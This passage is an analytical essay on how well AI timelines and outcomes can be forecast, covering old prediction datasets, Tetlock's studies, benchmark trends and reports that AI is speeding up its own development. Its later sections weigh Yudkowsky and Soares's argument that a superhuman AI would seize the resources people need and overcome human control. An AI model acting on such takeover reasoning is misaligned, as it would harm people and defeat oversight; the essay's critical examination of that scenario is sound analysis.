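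AI Impacts, Grace's research project, had already edited the collection and analysed it again in 2015. In its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AGI researchers gave earlier dates than other AI researchers, and people who made public statements gave earlier dates than similar people who answered surveys. We should expect this gap between statements and surveys if someone who thinks AI is 20 years away is more likely to write an article about it than someone who thinks it is 200 years away. Readers who learn about AI forecasts mainly from articles and interviews will therefore think researchers expect AI sooner than they actually do.

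In the new analysis, the correlation between age and predicted wait was practically zero (−0.017). This casts doubt on the common joke that futurists expect wonderful technology to arrive just in time to save them from dying, because older people would then predict shorter waits.

Early AI researchers' reputation for wild optimism comes from a few outspoken people, while many more of their colleagues were cautious and turned out to be more accurate. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, was among the optimists. He wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. The collection contains only six predictions from before 1980, and these probably gave earlier dates than later predictions did. But in the 1970s the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 67 AI and computer science researchers, who were "not especially optimistic", according to AI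 Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions*. Most of them seem to have expected human-level AI to take more than 40 years. Armstrong and Sotala had counted the whole survey as a single prediction.

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, looked closely at five well-known cases. These include both optimists and sceptics, from the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, who hoped that a small group could make a significant advance in one summer, to Dreyfus, who criticised AI. They concluded that experts are generally overconfident and should express more uncertainty. Five cases can't establish this on their own, because the sample is small and was chosen for its fame.

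Past failures to predict human-level AI do not by themselves justify ignoring new predictions. Nobody had built human-level AI by 2012, so every prediction that had come due by then was bound to be too early. Any prediction in the collection that named the correct year would still have been pending. Until human-level AI arrives, every prediction that has come due will have failed, even if some forecasters are excellent.

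Disagreement between experts is better evidence that their forecasts are inaccurate. Suppose half of a group predicts that transformative AI will arrive in 2030 and the other half predicts 2080. The group's average error will be at least 25 years no matter when AI arrives, so we can tell that the group is inaccurate without waiting. This doesn't apply to forecasters who spread their probability over many years, as Lifland does, because they don't claim to know the year.

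The popularity of "15 to 25 years" also looks suspicious, as if people choose a date that is soon enough to be exciting but still safely distant. A more charitable explanation is that they believe in a constant hazard rate. Someone who puts that rate at about 1/29 per year will always say that AI has an even chance of arriving within 20 years. But the same rate gives only a one in eight chance of going 60 years without success, so after such a long wait they should have started to suspect that the true rate was lower.

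### Why old forecasts are hard to grade

In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy investigated how accurate forecasts made ten or more years ahead tend to be. He searched for studies that had graded large collections of old forecasts, and found mainly that it is hard to learn much from them.

Many of the forecasts are too vague to grade clearly. In 1964, for example, forecasters predicted that automation would advance by 2000 from "menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether a machine would count as "high-IQ" if it did well only on IQ tests, or if it beat people at chess. By 2000 computers had beaten the world chess champion but could not hold a sensible conversation, so whether the forecast came true depends on how strictly it is graded. People may well disagree in the same way about whether forecasts of AGI have come true.

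Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. One forecast from 1967 was that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 or over by 2000. Muehlhauser found that the two available sources gave substantially different figures, and that one counted only people aged 15 or over.

Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they gave each one a 50 per cent chance, but badly overconfident if they gave each one 90 per cent. A forecaster can get a high score by choosing easy questions, so judging skill requires comparing the forecasts with a simple alternative, such as continuing the existing trend or asking educated members of the public at the time. Such comparisons are hardly ever available.

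Muehlhauser's examples include two forecasts for the year 2000. One from 1980 put the world's population at 6.35 billion, and one from 1972 put carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million. The true figures were about 6.1 billion and 370, so both forecasts were within about 4 per cent. That is impressive over 20 or 28 years, but both quantities change slowly and smoothly, so success with them is little evidence that anyone can predict when something will be invented.

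He also worried that the forecasters had little reason to be careful, because as far as he could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent of these exercises ever went back to check the results. Hardly any studies could show why some forecasts did better than others, because almost none had assigned methods to people at random. He was unsure whether the results would apply to his own organisation, which makes different kinds of forecasts and trains its staff differently.

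Muehlhauser paid the researchers behind one large study to grade a set of long-range forecasts. They treated every forecast as a claim that something would first happen in about a certain year, which produced some strange verdicts. He advised against drawing any major conclusions from the result. Funders rarely say this about research they have paid for, which makes his pessimism more believable.

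Muehlhauser found that we mostly don't know how accurate long-range forecasts are. The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that nobody can forecast AI decades ahead because such forecasts always fail, or the claim that forecasters have a good record.

### How accuracy changes with distance

The best evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent about two decades asking experts questions about politics and economics. Each question had a fixed set of answers, such as whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same over ten years, so he could compare the experts with random guessing. He measured calibration by squaring the gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. A score of 0.01 means an expert's probabilities were typically off by about 10 percentage points, and 0.04 means about 20.

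Tetlock wrote that experts' accuracy declined *toward* chance, but people often cite him for the stronger claim that experts do no better than chance beyond five years. Muehlhauser looked up the scores and found a smaller difference between short-term and long-term forecasts than he had assumed. The "long-term" forecasts in Tetlock's 2005 book mostly covered three to five years, because few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due.

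Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project, which identified the first superforecasters, covered shorter periods, usually one to six months. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters were no better than chance at judging which outcome was more likely. Superforecasters clearly beat chance and were roughly as accurate as they were 125 days before closing. Muehlhauser says this is at least compatible with their accuracy declining fairly slowly over longer periods.

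The choice of questions affects these results a great deal. It is much easier to predict that the Sun will still exist in ten years than to predict a coin toss ten minutes ahead. A question such as "Will there be a large earthquake by December?" also gets easier as December approaches, because less time remains and forecasters know whether an earthquake has already happened. Accuracy therefore doesn't decline at a single rate as forecasts look further ahead, and a curve based on election forecasts may be completely wrong for AI.

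In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock and colleagues (2023) checked forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which would see their borders change over the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, even in the short term. Accuracy also fell faster on borders as the forecasts looked further ahead.

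This is evidence that experts can know something useful 25 years ahead. But Tetlock and colleagues chose things that rarely change, so that forecasters would have a reasonable chance of success. A nuclear weapons programme also takes years and uses methods physicists have understood since the 1940s. If AGI mainly requires more chips and electricity, it may be similar to a nuclear weapons programme. If it requires an unknown idea, as Deutsch thinks, border changes may be a better comparison.

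*Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) examined predictions from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment that armies would have by 2020. Kott and Perconti judged the predictions quite accurate overall. The forecasters did much better with technologies for gathering and processing information than with those meant to have physical effects. This is encouraging for anyone forecasting AI, but many of the technologies that armies would have in 2020 already existed in some form in the 1990s.

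The other study graded predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky asked the research consultancy Arb Research to do it because he wanted to know whether people who make bold long-range predictions usually end up looking silly. Arb collected several hundred predictions that had come due. Excluding the ambiguous ones, Asimov and Clarke were right a little under half the time and Heinlein about a quarter of the time.

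In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, his essay on the results, Karnofsky thought that being right nearly half the time was respectable for difficult predictions by people who weren't trying very hard to be accurate. The software engineer Dan Luu disagreed in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*. He thought Arb had been far too generous, giving credit for statements that were vague or only loosely true. He graded several professional futurists himself and found that most were wrong the great majority of the time. Kurzweil was right about 7 per cent of the time. The people who did well tended to know their subject in detail and to learn from their earlier mistakes.

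Luu and Karnofsky can reach opposite conclusions from the same predictions because the predictions are vague, as Muehlhauser warned, and because the three writers who made them gave no probabilities. Getting nearly half right is good if Clarke thought his predictions might well happen, but very bad if he was sure of them. The three writers' results give us little reason to trust or distrust someone who now says AGI has a 40 per cent chance of arriving by 2050.

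### Scored forecasts about AI

Recent forecasts about AI avoid some of these problems because the forecasters gave numbers that others can check, but these forecasts cover only a few years.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and most of the others experts on particular risks, forecast events as far away as 2100. One question was whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a very hard competition for school students, by 2025. The superforecasters gave this a 2.3 per cent chance and the AI experts 8.6 per cent. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal standard.

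The *Brier score* is a common way to grade such forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. On this question the superforecasters scored 0.95 and the experts 0.84, while a forecast of 50 per cent, which requires no knowledge of AI, would have scored 0.25.

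One bad result isn't conclusive, because things with an 8.6 per cent chance happen about one time in twelve. But the forecasters also underestimated progress on other AI tests with early deadlines, including tests of mathematics and general knowledge. These mistakes are not independent, because if AI improves faster than you expect, you will probably be wrong about every test at once. Several misses may therefore amount to one large surprise. Even so, they show that an excellent record on short questions about politics did not make people good at forecasting AI three years ahead, and it would be odd to assume that such a record makes them good at forecasting AI 30 years ahead.

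In 2026 the Institute similarly found that recent results on AI benchmarks suggested the median expert on its newer panel was substantially underestimating progress. The same panel's answers imply about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050, so the finding is some reason to think that figure is too low. It is unclear how much too low, because the panel's definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation, and an expert could underestimate progress on mathematics tests and still be right about how long it will take to automate the last few jobs.

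Forecasters can also be too optimistic. AI Futures Project compared the numerical predictions for the rest of 2025 in its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, with what happened. It concluded that AI had progressed at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and later changed this to "more like 75%". A development that the scenario placed two years after publication would take about 37 months at the first rate and 32 months at the second.

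The group graded its own work, which is a reason for caution, though the grade wasn't flattering. Few people expected faster progress than *AI 2027* describes, and a forecast that was too fast by roughly a third to a half was probably closer to the truth than most of those made by people who thought the scenario absurd. But the grade covers only the first few months, when progress depended mainly on companies continuing what they were already doing. The most dramatic part comes later, when AI takes over AI research and progress speeds up enormously. A forecaster could be nearly right about the first few months because existing trends continued, and still be completely wrong that this speed-up would follow.

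## What recent AI progress says about possibility and about dates

AI systems improved very quickly between 2024 and 2026. People cite this progress as evidence that transformative AI is possible and that it is near, but it can support one conclusion much more than the other. For example, someone who expected AGI in 2070 may also have expected AI to be excellent at mathematics and programming by 2026, and would then have little reason to change the date.

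### What the measurements show

One of AI's steepest improvements has been in mathematics. The research organisation Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a set of problems ranging from olympiad level to ones that challenge specialists. When Epoch released the hardest tier, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5 per cent of the problems. In September 2026, according to the technology outlet QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent.

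Those scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected many faulty problems in between and cut the set from 50 to 43. The test also can't measure further progress now that almost all of its problems have been solved. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often reach this point within two years of release. They add that questions from widely used tests have turned up in AI training data, so a high score may partly reflect memorization.

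The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score that can keep rising after AI systems master any single test. Epoch AI gives about 142 points to OpenAI's o1 (December 2024), 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025) and 167 to GPT-6 Astra. It estimates that the best score has grown by 14 points a year since late 2024. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's internal version of the index has grown by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. But nobody knows how many points AGI would require, so we can't infer from steady growth in the index how much progress is still needed.

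METR's task horizon at least has a familiar unit, the time a task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or roughly tripled each year. A later analysis, *METR Time Horizons*, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months.

An AI system's results can be very uneven on tasks near its time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Most of METR's tasks involve programming, machine learning or cybersecurity, and have clear goals that a computer can check. The horizon can be far shorter in other kinds of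 work. METR (2026) found that it was 40 to 100 times shorter when an AI system had to operate a computer by looking at the screen.

By May 2026, METR's test had too few long tasks to measure the best systems reliably. METR estimates the task length at which a system fails half the time, which requires the system to fail enough of the tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or longer, so METR (2026) warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

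*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), which METR published in November 2026, presents new results from longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a second-hand account based on reporting by The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish still doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

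The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler allowed for the uncertainty in how long people take to finish each task. This changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At one doubling every four months, an error that large moves a forecast date by only about five months.

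*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) describes a different problem. For AI systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Difficulty rises more regularly with task length above 30 minutes, where the best systems now are, but a forecaster can't assume that every past doubling required the same amount of progress.

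### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a forecaster, Hana, starts with a 20 per cent chance that AGI will never arrive, a 20 per cent chance that it will arrive by 2035, and a 60 per cent chance that it will arrive later. She then asks how likely the progress of 2024 to 2026 was in each case.

| When AGI arrives | Hana's probability before | Chance of the observed progress in this case | Hana's probability after |
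|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| By 2035 | 20% | 80% | 38% |
| After 2035 | 60% | 40% | 57% |

She gets the last column by multiplying the two percentages before it in each row, which gives 2, 16 and 24 per cent, and dividing each product by their total of 42 per cent.

Hana's probability that AGI will never arrive falls to about 5 per cent, because she thought such rapid progress would be surprising if AGI were never going to arrive. Her odds of arrival by 2035 against arrival after 2035 only double, from 1:3 to 2:3, because she thought rapid progress was fairly likely in both cases. She is now about 95 per cent sure that AGI will arrive eventually, but she still thinks it will probably arrive after 2035.

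Progress is evidence for one hypothesis over another only to the extent that they predicted different things. This also matters within "never", which covers more than one possibility. Suppose half of Hana's original 20 per cent was for AGI being impossible, and the other half was for a permanent ban or a collapse of civilization later in the century. A later ban or collapse gives her no reason to expect slow progress in 2025, so under that half she should give the observed progress a 40 per cent chance, the same as under "after 2035". "Never" then falls only to 11 per cent, and the ban or collapse makes up about four fifths of that.

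Hana could also go wrong by counting the same evidence several times. If she doubled the odds of "by 2035" against "after 2035" for each of five benchmark results, they would rise from 1:3 to more than 10:1. But these results aren't independent, just as the superforecasters' misses on several AI tests weren't, so five may be only slightly more informative than one.

### Forecasters who moved in different directions

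In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, reasoned much as Hana did. He had seen fairly good arguments for expecting very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a task horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of just over two hours. The horizon METR measures had been doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 historically. Progress had sped up, but GPT-5's result still counted against the very fast scenario. Someone who had expected the historical pace to continue would have had reason to move their forecast earlier based on the same figures.

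Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had the opposite experience. On 14 January 2026, she published predictions about AI progress that year. A month later, she wrote in the Planned Obsolescence post *i underestimated ai capabilities again* that her software engineering forecasts already seemed much too conservative.

On Metaculus, which combines many people's forecasts, the median date for "weakly general AI" moved later between August 2025 and July 2026, reaching August 2028. In the first months of 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates for an automated coder about a year and a half earlier. These forecasts could move in opposite directions without either group misreading the evidence, because they were about different things. Better programming by AI is direct evidence of when an automated coder will arrive, but less direct evidence of when one system will meet all the conditions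 of a broader test.

A later date on Metaculus also doesn't necessarily mean that forecasters found the year's progress disappointing. Eleven months passed between the two readings, so if the median moved six months later, for example, the expected wait would have shrunk by five months. Sarma and colleagues report that, over a longer period, estimates for milestones of the kind Metaculus uses fell from about 50 years away to about five, even when the milestone includes robotics.

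They also note that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. We should expect this if these people started with different ideas of what slow and fast routes to AGI would look like along the way.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

The most important new evidence for a continuing or accelerating trend comes from Anthropic. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and published their findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, its models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributes most of the acceleration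 to AI, mainly to researchers' use of it as an assistant.

If METR is right, the feedback loop in Davidson's model and the AI Futures model has already begun, which could bring AGI much sooner. Suppose AGI is 60 points away on an index that has been rising by 15 points a year. At that pace, the wait is four years. A single jump of 10 points would shorten it to three years and four months, and a lasting doubling of the pace would shorten it to two years. If the pace doubled immediately and doubled again each year after that, the wait would be 18 months.

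It is hard to tell which of these patterns the data show. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump with the release of Claude Mythos, but he thinks the unreleased models that METR included rule this out. A LessWrong user redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also matched the data quite well.

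Outsiders also can't check the argument properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caveats that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. METR also says its estimate could be too low if AI takes over more research tasks.

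People also disagree about what caused the acceleration. METR is confident that it did not come from faster growth in the computing power Anthropic used for training. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of it. If they are right, the faster pace is less likely to last, because a company can't increase its spending at an accelerating rate for very long.

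The assessment alarmed some forecasters. Kokotajlo said that the intelligence explosion now seemed likely to come in 2027 after all (Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026). Mowshowitz was less sure, and in *Quickly, There's No Time* he put the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He also asked why anyone had needed METR to tell them what the companies had been saying for months. Someone who already expected a finding like METR's should barely change their dates because of it, however dramatic it is.

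### The case for a slowdown or a missing ingredient

*METR Time Horizons* gives a reason why progress might slow. Much of the recent improvement came from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Companies at first used little of their computing power for this, so they could increase the amount very quickly. A company that uses 1 per cent of its computing power for reinforcement learning can increase that tenfold and still have 90 per cent left for other things. Once the share reaches 50 per cent, doubling it would require giving up everything else or buying more computers.

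The analysis predicted that this would slow progress in 2026 or 2027. If the second-hand figure of 3.6 months is correct, METR's task horizon showed no such slowdown by November 2026. Toby Ord also expects progress to slow. But a person can expect a slowdown and still expect AGI soon. *METR Time Horizons* suggests a median wait of about three years.

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus make a different objection. They think language models lack something essential to human-level intelligence. If so, the existing trends could continue for years without leading to AGI, because they don't measure progress on what is missing.

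METR's newest results give this view some support. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where it may take years to learn whether the choice was good. METR therefore asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, and its own researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The systems also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

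Users see something similar. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz says that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, can solve extremely hard problems but often has trouble working out what the user wants.

These failures don't show whether the missing ability is a permanent obstacle or one that later systems will overcome, as earlier systems overcame many others. METR has only just begun to measure judgement in this way. LeCun and Marcus will have a much stronger case if several generations of models get much better at programming but no better at designing tests, and a weaker one if the test designs improve along with everything else.

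Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues that benchmarks are misleading even for programming and research. He looked at internal data from Google and OpenAI on how often AI agents succeed at work that researchers actually give them. At Google, the agents reached 80 per cent success on tasks that take people about 9 minutes. At OpenAI, the figure was about 16 minutes after he adjusted for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Benchmark-based estimates of these task lengths were 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

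A gap is unsurprising because METR's tasks come with complete instructions, while real work often depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project. The people METR times are also new to each task, so they take longer than an expert who does that kind of work every day.

If the horizon doubles every four months and the gap stays this size, AI will reach any given length of real task only about 21 months after it reaches that length on the benchmark. The delay would be much longer if AI improved more slowly on real work than on the benchmark. Naam thinks this is happening, because the horizon for OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied.

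OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) still shows considerable progress. Between March and October, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks that take four to eight. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models. According to iXBT, OpenAI warns that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the agents improved. If those tasks were harder, the figures understate the progress.

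Data on real work are more relevant than benchmark scores to forecasting when AI will do most jobs or most scientific research, so Naam's argument is a good reason to predict a somewhat later date. But he relies on a few months of data from OpenAI and a single reading from Google, which is not enough to show that the gap will keep growing.

### Which claims of impossibility the results have refuted

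In 2022 LeCun said that a language model would never learn, for example, that an object on a table moves when you push the table. He believed that no text explained this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would not know it. GPT-4, released the following year, correctly answered a question about this example.

That refutes his example, but not his broader view that language models won't reach human-level intelligence. Most of the recent results are likewise very strong evidence against claims that AI would never do some particular thing it now does, such as solve the hardest FrontierMath problems or complete a programming task that takes a person all day. They are weaker evidence against the claim that it will never do *everything* people can do.

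The claim that language models only remix what people have written is now harder to defend, or at least less important. GPT-6 Astra may have solved the Tier 4 problems, which challenge specialists, by recombining known methods. If so, recombining known methods may also be enough for a large part of the work people do for a living.

Benchmark results have little bearing on Searle's argument, because he granted from the start that his Chinese room gave excellent answers. They have no bearing on the claim that no machine could be conscious, since none of these tests measures consciousness. They also don't refute Lucas's argument, because he never denied that a machine could prove difficult theorems. A test score can't refute van Rooij's theorem either, though it can make us doubt that the theorem applies to the abilities we care about.

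Fast progress also doesn't show that people will keep developing AI, and could make them more likely to stop. In 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down together. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, disagreed. A voluntary slowdown is very far from a permanent ban, but few people would have called for a slowdown if AI had not improved so quickly.

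## Whether the outcome can be foreseen better than the date

Some people are sure what will happen when AI surpasses us, though they don't claim to know when it will. Vernor Vinge held an early version of this view, writing in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983 that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. Fisher and Severini recount that he was surer of this than of the technical process behind it, which he considered unimportant.

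But Vinge claimed to know very little about what would follow. In the passage reprinted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he compares the change to the centre of a black hole and expects the world to "pass far beyond our understanding". As a novelist, he had to imagine a nuclear war slowing technology down before he could set an intelligible story more than a century ahead. In a 1995 interview that Elon University quotes, he called his prediction "very narrow". He predicted that if people ever made machines as smart as themselves, smarter machines would soon follow and the human era would end, but he thought everything after that was unknowable.

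Vinge (1993), in *The coming technological Singularity*, listed four routes to superhuman intelligence, including computers that work so closely with their users that the users count as superhuman, and biological improvements to the brain. Several routes make an outcome more predictable only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose each of the four has a 40 per cent chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87 per cent. But Vinge said three of them depended largely on better computer hardware. If those three succeed or fail together, the chance drops to 64 per cent.

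In the same paper he predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, but 2023 passed without it. By 2005 he had become more careful about the event as well as the date. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), he said that the singularity was "not at all a sure thing", though he thought it the most likely future that didn't involve a catastrophe. Two years later he gave a talk called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?", which he lists in his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*.

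### Melting ice and losing at chess

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) make the much bolder prediction that if anyone uses anything like present methods to build an AI far more intelligent than people, it will kill everyone on Earth.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't predict when dangerous AI will be developed. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states that nobody knows, and that there is a strong chance nobody will know until it is too late for governments to act. They do have rough expectations. In 2021 Soares put the chance of AGI by 2070 at around 85 per cent, according to *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. In 2025 MIRI wrote in *The Problem* that it would be uncomfortable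 ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the difference by separating easy predictions from hard ones. If you drop an ice cube into hot water, you can't predict where any particular molecule will go, but you know that the ice will melt. Similarly, you know that you will lose at chess to a far stronger opponent, even though you can't predict their moves, since predicting every move would require you to play just as well yourself.

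Yudkowsky used the chess example years earlier in *Belief in Intelligence*, with world champion Garry Kasparov as the opponent. He also imagined a friend driving him to the airport through a city he didn't know. He couldn't guess which way the friend would turn at any junction, but he could predict that they would arrive at the airport.

We can predict that ice will melt and that Kasparov will win at chess, but for different reasons. Ice in hot water melts without anything guiding it, because nearly every arrangement of water molecules at that temperature is liquid. Most sequences of chess moves don't end in a win for Kasparov, but he steers the game towards a result we know he wants, and he is good enough to get there whatever his opponent does.

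We don't know what a superhuman AI would want, so we can't predict the outcome the way we predict that Kasparov will win a chess game. Yudkowsky and Soares have to argue that nearly any goal would lead to much the same result. The usual argument is that almost any ambitious goal is easier to achieve with more energy and materials, and with nobody able to interfere. An AI that wanted to prove theorems and one that wanted to make paperclips could both have a reason to take the resources people need to live.

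This makes the prediction more like the one about ice, with possible goals in place of arrangements of molecules. But the prediction depends on which goals training tends to produce, not just on how many goals are possible, because developers don't pick an AI's goals at random. Similarly, most possible strings of letters are gibberish, but most books make sense because writers don't choose letters at random.

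Yudkowsky and Soares think developers have very little control over the goals an AI ends up with. They distinguish prediction from steering, and *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of an AI that learns to predict what a webcam pointed at the sky will see next. Any method that works well will predict blue, grey or black, and none will predict plaid, because the sky determines the right answer. Nothing comparable determines where an AI should steer, so two equally capable systems could have very different goals. This is a good reason to think that capability alone won't make an AI safe, but it doesn't show that training will nearly always produce a deadly goal. That depends on the methods developers use and how well they can test the results.

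A reader's comment on *Belief in Intelligence* raises a related difficulty. You can predict that a pinball will end up at the bottom of the machine without knowing its path, because it tends to roll downwards from almost everywhere. To predict where AI will end up, you need an equally general fact about the steps along the way. Gravity has worked on every pinball so far, but nobody has yet seen a superhuman AI.

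The chess example also depends on both players starting with equal pieces. A program that began without its queen and rooks would lose to many people it could otherwise beat easily. People currently control the factories, power stations and armies, so an AI would have to be clever enough to make up for a very bad starting position. It is harder to judge how clever it would need to be, and how much help people would give it, than to predict who will win an ordinary game of chess.

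### Is it really an easy call?

Several reviewers think the book is too confident. Bayesian Investor's *If Anyone Builds It* (2025) recommends the book but suggests reading it with Arthur C. Clarke's First Law in mind. The law says that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he says something is possible, and very probably wrong when he says something is impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares are neither elderly nor conventional scientists, but they may well be right that AI could kill everyone and wrong that nobody could prevent this with present methods.

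The second claim is a kind of "never", so it has to cover ways of making AI safe that nobody has thought of yet. Yudkowsky and Soares partly answer this by arguing that people may get only one try. An engineer whose bridge collapses can build a better one, but nobody could learn from a mistake that killed everyone. Having only one try makes success less likely than in most engineering, though it doesn't make failure certain.

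Kraus (2025) argues in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that the conclusion of Yudkowsky and Soares's book depends on several questions nobody has settled. If they had an 80 per cent chance of being right about each of three independent questions, they would have a 51 per cent chance of being right about all three. That would be an excellent reason to stop building such machines, but it would not make the forecast an easy call.

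People who expect powerful AI soon also disagree widely about the outcome. Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance that things go "really really badly" at 25 per cent, according to Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*. He and MIRI both think that AI more capable than people may be close, but they disagree more about what will follow. This suggests that the outcome is harder to predict than the melting of ice, although one of them could simply be wrong about an easy question.

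The AI company Mechanize attacked Yudkowsky and Soares's book in an essay reposted on a forum as *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*. Mechanize has an obvious interest in the argument, but the complaint that the book's prediction is unfalsifiable deserves an answer. Nobody can test a prediction about superhuman AI until such an AI exists, and if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, nobody will survive to record the result. The prediction that people will be fine can't be tested in advance either. But researchers can test some of the assumptions behind both predictions, such as whether AI systems pursue the goals their developers intended, and whether getting them to do so becomes easier or harder as they improve.

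Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, points out that many predictions of catastrophe have failed, including Yudkowsky's earlier claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010 at the latest. Shariatmadari adds that someone can be overconfident, inconsistent and a "serial doom-monger" and still be right, and that readers have every incentive to disbelieve the book's argument. The missed date is a reason to trust Yudkowsky less as a forecaster, but the new argument relies on different premises, which people still have to judge on their merits.

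### How fast could intelligence grow?

Forecasts of catastrophe often assume that AI will quickly become far more intelligent than people by improving itself. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that this assumption has too little support. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but doubts that its intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate for long enough to exceed ours by orders of magnitude.

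One model Thorstad criticizes comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In it, an AI's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad compares this with a 1960 model in which the world's population becomes infinite by 2026. Population growth had been accelerating, but it then slowed, and the United Nations now expects around 11 billion people in 2100.

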